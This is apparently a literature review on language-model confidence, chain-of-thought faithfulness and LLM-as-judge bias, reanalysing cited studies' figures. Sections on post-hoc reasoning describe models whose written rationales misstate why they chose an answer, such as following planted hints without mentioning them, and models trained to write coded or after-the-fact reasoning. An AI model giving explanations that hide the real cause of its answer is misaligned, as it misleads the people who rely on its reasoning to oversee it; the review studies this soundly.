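The advantage of direct answers disappeared when the researchers used the confidence that QwQ-32B wrote in its answer instead of its token probabilities. At the 1% limit, the model caught 30.6% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 16.8% with reasoning when scored by token probabilities. When scored by written confidence, it caught 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with reasoning. Models tend to write only a few values, such as 90 or 95, so many texts get the same score and a threshold cannot separate them. People using a model that hides its token probabilities may therefore be unable to use the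 scores that made direct answers better.

### Does reasoning make models overconfident?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that extra reasoning can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

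The average confidence in the table is calculated from the accuracy and the gap between confidence and accuracy that the paper reports. The last column is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, the researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the sizes of those differences.

| Requested reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
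|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The reported calibration errors and gaps cannot both be right. Overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another in the overall gap, but the calibration error counts both, so it can never be smaller than the gap. With no reasoning, the reported gap implies a calibration error of at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value.

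The model was much less overconfident when it reasoned, even briefly, which suggests the opposite of the paper's title. Its confidence was very high under every instruction and rose by only about three points, while its accuracy rose by up to 28. Step-by-step reasoning did worse than two or three sentences of reasoning, but with only about 40 to 50 usable answers per instruction, the difference could easily be due to chance.

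Even that conclusion is tentative, because only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may be more likely to hedge when it is uncertain, which would exclude those responses from the results. They also tested a larger Llama model, but only without reasoning. Kraisingkorn and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reasoning induces overconfidence, but the paper's numbers do not support that claim.

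### The instructions around a confidence score

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much a confidence score depends on the text before it. They had five small open-weight models answer questions from four datasets. They then kept each answer fixed and measured the probability of its tokens after different prompts, so any change in the score had to come from the prompt.

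The table gives the AUC for how well the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The third figure comes from the AUC of the models' stated confidence, 0.702, and its reported difference from the token probabilities' AUC.

| Text before the answer | AUC |
|---|---|
| The question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
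| An added instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| A request for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" before the answer | 0.757 |

Moving "Answer:" into the model's reply had little effect, but simply telling the model to give a short answer greatly improved the ranking. The average probability of the answers also rose, from 14.9% with the first prompt to 73.2% with the last.

None of these prompts let the model reason before answering, so the study does not test output order. It does support the earlier point that comparing orders requires matched instructions, although wording seems to matter less when the model chooses from fixed options. In Kim and Kang's multiple-choice version, changing the prompt altered the comparison with stated confidence by 0.043 on average, against 0.189 for free answers. Kraisingkorn and colleagues' YES/NO questions are closer to the multiple-choice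 version.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answer and asked only for its probability, the models' stated confidence averaged just 5.6 points higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one. It was also 4.4 points higher for their own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

### Forecasting future events

Forecasting questions are a stricter test because the answers do not exist when the model is trained. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models without native reasoning 100 yes/no questions about December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. Topics included elections, conflicts, weather and interest rates. The basic prompt requested only a probability, and 37 other prompts changed it or added to it.

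One added sentence told the model to work step by step and explain its reasoning. It improved the Brier score by 0.011, or about 5% of the models' typical score of 0.21 to 0.23. On its own, an effect of this size relative to its uncertainty would occur by chance about 4% of the time. After a correction for testing 37 prompts, that figure is about 25%, so the study gives only weak evidence that reasoning helped. (The paper's published figure of 77% seems to apply the correction twice.)

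Step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the basic prompt. This improves accuracy only if the forecasts move towards the actual outcome. A prompt for Bayesian reasoning produced an even larger average distance of 19.9 points and worsened the Brier score by 0.030. Another prompt, which had the model propose, evaluate and select an answer, worsened it by 0.033. These were the only two prompts with statistically significant effects.

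The Bayesian prompt failed here, although reasoning let models apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly in the protein task described earlier. The prompt in that task supplied the starting probabilities and the strength of the evidence. For a question about an election, the model has to come up with those numbers itself, and if they are wrong, correct arithmetic won't fix them. Prompts that asked for the historical frequency of similar events did slightly better than the basic prompt, by 0.011 to 0.014, but these gains were no more reliable than the one from step-by-step reasoning.

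Comparisons between models are less informative about output order. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from a prediction market and found a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the worst of the models tested, and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best. The paper attributes GPT-5.2's result to the extended reasoning, but two models from different companies differ in many other ways. Testing GPT-5.2 with less reasoning would have been a fairer test of that explanation.

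A similar problem affects *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). DeepSeek V3 seemed to forecast better than its reasoning counterpart R1 when asked for a direct prediction, but R1 did better when the models made their predictions through a story, with a Brier score of 0.245 against 0.269. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.025.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) varied the reasoning effort of a single model, GPT-5.4, on 90 prediction-market questions settled in May 2026. A plain forecaster that could think and search the web did markedly worse at low effort. A structured forecaster, which broke each question into factors and searched for evidence on each one, performed comparatively steadily across effort levels. At low effort, the plain forecaster may have judged its evidence less well, or it may have found less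 evidence. Giving every effort level the same articles would separate these effects.

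## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning

A rationale can change a judgement only if the judgement is still open when the model starts writing. Some researchers test this by cutting or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Others examine the model's internal activity before and during the reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several tests that researchers still use. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote 100 samples of reasoning, averaging about four sentences each, and chose an answer after each sample.

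In the *early answering* test, the researchers cut each sample after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. In the *adding mistakes* test, they put a model-written error into one sentence, let the original model continue the reasoning from there, and asked for an answer again.

To summarise each test, they plotted how often the new answer matched the original against the share of the original reasoning they had kept. The area above that curve is 0 if the answer never changes, and a larger area means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

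| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
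| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on algebra, but in less than 10% on the three school science tasks. Tasks where the answer depended more on the reasoning did not always gain more accuracy from it. LogiQA showed the second-strongest dependence but gained only one percentage point, and HellaSwag lost almost five.

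On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. When the task was addition, answers changed less often if the model was larger or the sum was easier. An answer therefore seems more likely to be settled before the reasoning when the model can find it without writing out any steps.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so they concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning.

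### What later work changed

The result with dots no longer holds for many models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most, while GLM-5 did not improve significantly. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped only when it came after the question, as we would expect if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the problem. When Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

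These gains make it harder to interpret a common measure, the number of answers that change when filler replaces the reasoning. *CASE* (2026), which aims to make reasoning more faithful, still uses this measure. If a recent model keeps its answer, it may have settled the answer in advance or worked it out while processing the filler.

Tests that insert errors have a different problem, which Garcia (2026) demonstrated in *The Last Word Often Wins* using worked solutions to school maths questions. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the written answer, so the large drop did not show that the last third contained the important calculations.

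Garcia also gave models correct solutions that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. A small judge might likewise copy the verdict at the end of a rationale, regardless of the reasoning before it.

Lanham and colleagues' samples also nearly always stated the answer near the end. Their finding that early answers differed from final ones still holds, but the point at which the answer changed is a poor guide to which step mattered. When Garcia tested models during their own reasoning, fewer than 5% had fixed their answer early. In school maths, the answer therefore usually seems to come from the steps.

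### Predicting the answer from internal activity

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a formula that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as the answer the model will give.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models without native reasoning. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement followed from a description of the order of several objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything.

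They used 500 questions per task to find the direction that separates the two answers:

w = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no"

For each of 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction w. They also varied whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. The table shows the AUC for predicting the model's final answer.

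| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning often helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the model probably worked out many of those answers as it wrote.

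The strongest probes did more than detect the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B was right about anachronisms 87.8% of the time. If it answered "yes" and "no" about equally often, a probe that always gave the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.88. The actual probe reached 0.999, so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well.

### Why a readable answer need not be the cause

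An early signal can predict the final answer without determining it. One test sentence described a man speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Before any reasoning, the model's activations might represent only that something is impossible. The model might then write that iPhones did not exist in 1945 and base its answer on that statement. The probe would predict the answer even though the model reached it through the reasoning.

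Cox and colleagues tested the role of the reasoning by removing or replacing it, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In one of the exceptions, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, even though the probe's AUC there was 0.956. A probe can therefore predict a model's final answer before the reasoning begins, even when the model would answer differently without that reasoning.

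The researchers also had GPT-5 make small edits to each rationale so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it, which avoids the copying that Garcia found. The probes were almost perfect on both anachronisms and social acceptability, but the edited rationales changed 52% to 78% of the anachronism answers and only 10% to 38% of the social acceptability answers. The anachronism answers were therefore predictable but still open to change. In ordinary use, the model's own reasoning rarely contradicts its early leaning, so the final answer usually matches it.

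### Pushing the activity towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues then changed the activations directly, a method called *steering*. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe's direction:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers applied pushes of increasing strength to questions the model had answered correctly, and compared them with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to w.

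For every model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did. Cox and colleagues plot the rate of changed answers at each strength but do not give an overall figure. The random pushes generally levelled off near 50%, the rate we would expect if the model were guessing. The gap between the two kinds of push was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, because random pushes had less effect on them.

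Unlike the probe, steering provides evidence that activity along this direction can affect the answer, but it does not show that the early activity normally determines the answer. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may only have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. They note that stopping the steering just before the answer would help to separate these possibilities.

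The reasoning that followed a successful push was often poor. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues argue that coherent false claims like this show that the push did not simply break the model's reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 changed answers, GPT-5-mini found false claims that supported the conclusion in only 47. In another 40, the claims were true but did not support the conclusion, and in 108 they were false and did not support it either. Many pushes therefore seem to have damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it.

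The results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which has native reasoning. Its probes had lower AUCs on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did.

### Early answers in models with native reasoning

Other studies have found early decisions in models with native reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could sometimes predict, before such a model had produced any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the reversed decision.

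How early the answer is settled also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, comparing a probe with a separate model that read the reasoning so far and tried to tell which answer it had reached. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reasoning revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved gradually. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

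For 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer stayed at or above 90% throughout the reasoning. Taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens.

Some of the reasoning did change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote that Python 3 behaves differently, the probe's prediction changed. Across the MMLU questions, reconsiderations and similar changes of direction made up 4.5% of reasoning steps when the model was less certain and 2.0% when it was confident throughout.

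In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a model's decision whether to act or abstain stayed hard to predict for most of its reasoning. Three quarters of the way through, the probe's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. It rose to 0.976 at the end. A probe at the end may partly detect what the reasoning has just stated, so the late rise does not show exactly when the model decided.

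A probe can also pick up an option that the model is only about to mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in a puzzle. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The researchers then replaced the model's activations with ones recorded just before it named a different candidate. The model named that other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

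The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with native reasoning, on MMLU. There, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option mentioned. The task, the model and the type of probe all changed between the two tests, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

### Confidence during the reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three kinds of model on nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering common sense, law-school admission tests, short mysteries and graduate-level science. Three models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Two had learned native reasoning through reinforcement learning. The other three were *distilled*, meaning they had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

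The researchers tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning and also compared that answer with the one each model gave before any reasoning. The table shows how often the two differed. The accuracy gain is the average of the paper's results for each model and dataset, with each dataset counted equally.

| Kind of model | Answers changed | Accuracy gain | Changes that were corrections |
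|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.5 points | 2–51% |
| Native reasoning | 24% | 13.6 points | 57–78% |
| Distilled | 65% | 29.8 points | 46–73% |

The last column gives the range of corrections that the other two columns allow. The accuracy gain equals the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, and the remaining changes replace one wrong answer with another. For native reasoning, between 13.6 and 18.8 of the 24 points of changed answers must therefore be corrections. For instruction-tuned models, corrections can make up no more than about half of the changes, because nearly as many answers were spoiled as corrected.

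The instruction-tuned models' confidence was usually flat, which suggests that their reasoning mostly justified the first answer. Their confidence moved more on the graduate-level science questions, though often without improving accuracy. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step. Of the other two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence was often flat, while QwQ-32B's moved more, even when its answer stayed the same. Almost half of these two models' average accuracy gain came from logic games, where their accuracy rose by 57 and 53 points.

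The distilled models' high rate of change partly reflects poor first answers. Before reasoning, the distilled version of Qwen-32B got 19% of the common-sense questions right, about what guessing among five options would give. The related Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 87%. Yet the distilled model scored 86% on reading comprehension without reasoning, so it was capable of answering directly. It may have been able to answer many of the common-sense questions too, and the request for an immediate answer may have failed to elicit those answers. A change from a guess to a reasoned answer shows that the reasoning was useful, but not that it reversed an answer that was already settled.

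### Reasoning that matters but misdescribes the cause

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added hints to the prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

In some distilled models, confidence in the answer suggested by a hint rose during the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. If the hint had settled the answer at once, confidence should have been high before the reasoning began. The hint seems to have shaped the reasoning, which then led the model to the suggested answer while giving a false impression of why the model chose it.

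The reverse also happened when QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint but its confidence was already high before the reasoning and barely changed. In these cases, the explanation correctly mentioned the hint but had little effect on the answer. A judge's rationale could therefore pass a test of whether reasoning affects the answer and fail a test of whether it describes the causes correctly, or vice versa.

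### Models trained to reason after the fact

It is hard to check whether a test can detect post-hoc reasoning in ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain whether a given piece of their reasoning was post-hoc. Liu and colleagues addressed this by training versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to reason in known, faulty ways. The tasks were rearranging binary strings, calculating dates and finding the largest connected area in a grid.

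The researchers produced post-hoc reasoning by putting the correct answer in the prompt and training the model on 5,000 examples per task to write plausible reasoning for it. They trained another version to write its reasoning in a code and a third to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer.

They then tested three measures of how much the probability of the model's answer depends on its reasoning. *Necessity*, defined earlier, removes the reasoning. *Paraphrasability* rewords it, and *substantivity* replaces it with reasoning about something else.

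Necessity distinguished the post-hoc model from the starting model on all three tasks, and the difference grew with training. Paraphrasability detected the coded reasoning, though its signal sometimes faded later in training. Substantivity detected the model that wrote about unrelated problems. Liu and colleagues didn't predict how paraphrasability or substantivity would respond to post-hoc reasoning, so the post-hoc model doesn't test those two measures.

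The test on which the necessity measure succeeded was easy, because the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt. The model could still copy that answer when the reasoning was removed, so the removal was bound to make little difference. An ordinary judge isn't given the answer and has to reach its early verdict by itself. A harder test would be to train a model to memorise the answers, leave them out of the prompt, and check whether necessity still falls.

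### From choices to graded scores

Most of these studies ask whether the model picked the same option before and after reasoning. For a graded score, that question misses some changes. Suppose a judge rates an essay from 1 to 5 with these invented probabilities:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 10% | 50% | 40% | 3.3 |
| After reasoning | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.7 |

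The most likely score is 3 both times, so counting changed answers would show no effect. But the mean falls by 0.6 points, enough to move the essay from above to below another essay with a mean of 3.0.

Judging a probe by its AUC could hide an even larger effect. If reasoning lowered every essay's score by one point, early activity could still predict the final ranking perfectly. Shifts of that size are realistic, since Chen and colleagues found a two-point rise with GPT-4.

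Counting changed answers can also exaggerate the effect of reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge might move from 71 to 73 just because it sampled different words. A study of graded scores therefore needs to use the separate branches and repeated runs described earlier, and compare mean scores.

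## Misleading labels, prior beliefs and persuasive reasoning

Probes can often predict a model's answer before it writes any reasoning. That early preference is a good sign if it comes from the text the model is judging. But it could come from a label naming the text's author, the model's prior beliefs, or another model's persuasive explanation. Experimenters can separate these sources by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only factors that should not affect the answer.

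### Labels on equivalent summaries

Tapwal and colleagues asked five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters which summary was better in each of 1,000 pairs. In the main experiments, one language model had written both summaries in each pair, so they were usually similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The judges saw each pair without labels, or with labels crediting one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that extracts sentences from the source. The researchers also swapped these labels or replaced them with meaningless ones. They used three protocols:

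- **Brief reason:** the judge gives a verdict and explains it in two to four sentences.
- **Criteria-guided:** the prompt also tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Evidence-first:** the judge writes notes on each criterion, supporting each note with a quotation or reference. It may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

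The table shows how often each judge preferred the summary that the labels credited to a language model. The first number in each cell is without labels and the second is with them.

| Judge | Brief reason | Criteria-guided | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0%, 100% | 9.7%, 68.0% | 3.4%, 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0%, 86.0% | 11.0%, 66.0% | 3.7%, 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0%, 100% | 20.6%, 92.0% | 9.3%, 9.0% |
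| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0%, 75.0% | 16.8%, 86.7% | 5.8%, 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51.0%, 100% | 14.2%, 80.5% | 5.0%, 5.1% |

With the criteria-guided prompt, the labels turned most ties into preferences. The judges called 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs ties, but only 8% to 22% of the labelled ones. These shifts are larger than with the brief-reason prompt, but with that prompt the judges started near 50% and three of them reached 100%, so those three could not shift further.

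Even meaningless labels changed the verdicts with brief reasons, though not always in the same direction. Gemma-2-9B's preference for the same summary rose from 54% to 96%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 46% to 23%.

### Correcting the labels

In another condition, the judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then saw the correct labels and gave a second verdict. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the brief-reason and criteria-guided protocols, but only 5% to 22% under the evidence-first protocol. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the labels caused the revisions.

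Their other results make this doubtful. With the brief-reason prompt, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the same summary in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were correct or swapped. If these judges had responded only to the labels in front of them, correcting the labels would have changed nothing, yet they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts. They may have treated the correction as a sign that their first verdict was wrong. The study had no control that asked again without correcting the labels, so it does not show how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

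It is also unclear what the judges responded to in the labels. If they preferred language models' work, their verdicts should shift towards one summary under the correct labels and towards the other under the swapped ones. The verdict counts show a shift towards the same summary both times, but another table in the paper shows the opposite shift for the swapped labels.

When the two summaries were identical, the judges rated at least 97.6% of pairs as ties even though the labels differed. Labels may therefore matter mainly when the texts differ enough to give the judge something to cite. But the paper does not state which protocol this test used, and the evidence-first protocol mostly produced ties anyway.

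### Does fixing the evidence help?

The evidence-first protocol nearly eliminated the effect of the labels, but part of its stability comes from its rules. The judge may not change its notes and must score from them alone, so correcting the labels later should not alter the verdict. The same rules would preserve any bias in the notes, and the labels could introduce such bias because they are visible in the printed prompt while the judge writes its notes.

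The protocol also produced many more ties (82% to 94% without labels). As with the label-only judge described earlier, frequent ties make verdicts look stable. Ties were usually right for these pairs, but a useful judge must also recognise real differences. In a separate test against extractive summaries, the judges preferred the language model's summary almost every time, but it is unclear from the paper whether they used the evidence-first protocol.

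It is unclear whether the criteria-guided protocol tests reasoning before the verdict. The paper says the protocol requires notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed prompt lists the verdict before the explanation. If the judges received that prompt, their explanations could not have affected their verdicts, and any difference from the brief-reason protocol came from naming the four criteria. It is also unclear whether judges could declare a tie, because the printed brief-reason prompt allows ties but the text says judges had to pick a side.

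The main measure of label influence can also mislead. It is a ratio:

anchoring = L / (L + O + T)

Here L is the rise in verdicts for the summary the label favours, O the rise for the other summary and T the rise in ties, with any fall counted as zero. For Qwen2.5-7B under the evidence-first protocol, correct labels gave L = 0.010 and O = 0.003, a ratio of 0.77. For Llama-3.1-8B under the criteria-guided protocol, L was 0.550 and O was 0.056, a ratio of 0.91. Although the ratios look similar, the labels moved 1 verdict in 100 towards the favoured summary in the first case and 55 in 100 in the second.

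The absolute shifts are more informative for two further tests, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone.

| Change to one summary | Brief reason | Criteria-guided | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

The criteria-guided judges were the most easily swayed. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the criteria reward an assertive tone, and a judge could similarly use "completeness" to justify preferring padding. But the ranges for the first two protocols overlap, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so the difference between them is much less certain than the advantage of the evidence-first protocol.

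### Strong first beliefs

A model's existing preference for an answer can skew its reasoning even without a misleading label. Wan and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B was more certain before reasoning, it wrote shorter rationales, used more of them to explain the answer they supported and argued less against the alternatives. Its rationales were also more likely to support its first answer.

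Strong beliefs also seemed to weaken the influence of the rationale once the model had written it. When Mistral-7B was initially unsure of the answer, a relevant and explicit rationale tended to raise the probability of the answer it supported. This relationship was weaker when the model started out certain.

These are correlations, and some of them could arise because easy questions need less explanation and have fewer alternatives worth discussing. In a more direct test, a model chose an answer and then received another model's rationale for a different answer, much like the swapped rationales described earlier. The table shows how often the model adopted the rationale's answer.

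| Questions | Rationale by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Wan and colleagues interpret this resistance as *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. But an unbiased reasoner would show the same pattern. Suppose a rationale favours answer B over answer A with a likelihood ratio of 4:

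- A model that is 95% confident in A starts with odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives 4.75 to 1, or 83%, so it should keep A.
- A model that is 60% confident in A starts with odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 4 gives 0.375 to 1, or 27%, so it should switch to B.

Showing bias would require knowing how much each rationale should have influenced the model, or at least whether keeping its first answer made the model less accurate, and the table reports neither.

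Mistral-7B was also more likely to choose the answer its rationale supported if a step stated that answer as the conclusion (about 96% of the time, compared with 78% to 82% otherwise). The researchers had removed each rationale's final concluding sentence, so a verdict stated midway can also influence the choice. However, rationales with explicit conclusions may simply have been clearer.

Supplying the facts might reduce bias, because the model no longer selects which facts to recall. On 229 yes/no questions, reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when it had to recall the facts and by 7.4 when the prompt supplied them. For Llama3-8B, the gain grew from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but for OLMo2-7B it shrank from 3.5 to 2.6. This is weak evidence, because one point is about two questions.

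### Revising a conclusion when the rules are known

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested belief revision with puzzles whose rules determine the right answer. For example, a prompt might state that heavy blocks are usually on the table and that a certain block is heavy. The model should conclude that the block is on the table, but withdraw that conclusion if the next message calls the block an exception. The objects have made-up names so that models cannot rely on remembered facts.

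After each update, the model answered yes, no or unknown. The researchers compared its accuracy after supporting and contrary updates, using only the cases in which its previous answer was yes. "Default rules" in the table are generalisations like the one about heavy blocks. "Inheritance" puzzles involve properties that pass from a category to its members.

| Model | Default rules: supporting | Default rules: contrary | Inheritance: supporting | Inheritance: contrary |
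|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, with native reasoning | 87.1% | 20.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with native reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.3% | 90.8% |

Native reasoning almost closed Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules. Most of the change came from better revision after contrary updates (up 57 points), but some came from lower accuracy after supporting ones (down 10 points). GPT-5-mini also reasoned but still had a large gap on these rules, so native reasoning does not reliably remove the gap.

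Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but it could have a simpler cause, a tendency to answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would be right after every supporting update and wrong after every contrary one, which gives the largest possible gap. Cases in which the model starts from "no" and then receives supporting evidence would distinguish this tendency from a tendency to stick to an earlier conclusion, but the analysis excluded them.

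A model can also answer wrongly after a contrary update without having stuck to its initial answer. If it has been told that a block is an exception, it still can't infer where the block is, so it might reasonably reply "unknown", which the scoring appears to count as wrong. GPT-5-mini may have done this, since it wrongly kept its initial answer in only 2% of cases where the correct answer to a default-rules question changed between the start and the end.

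### Reversing two questions

For the default rules, the models also had to say whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. They normally did this after answering the yes/no question. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models without native reasoning, so the effect label served as a one-word analysis before the verdict.

The gap in the table is accuracy after supporting updates minus accuracy after contrary ones, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the model correctly labelled a contrary update as weakening.

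| Model | Gap, verdict first | Gap, effect first | Correct label, verdict first | Correct label, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8.2 | 10.5 | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −0.7 | 25.9 | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.7 | 84.0 | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.0 | 81.6 | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 | 30.5 | 66.5% | 53.3% |

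Naming the effect first did not help the models revise. The gap grew for five models and hardly changed for the sixth, Gemma-4-31B. The labels also became much less accurate in five of the six models.

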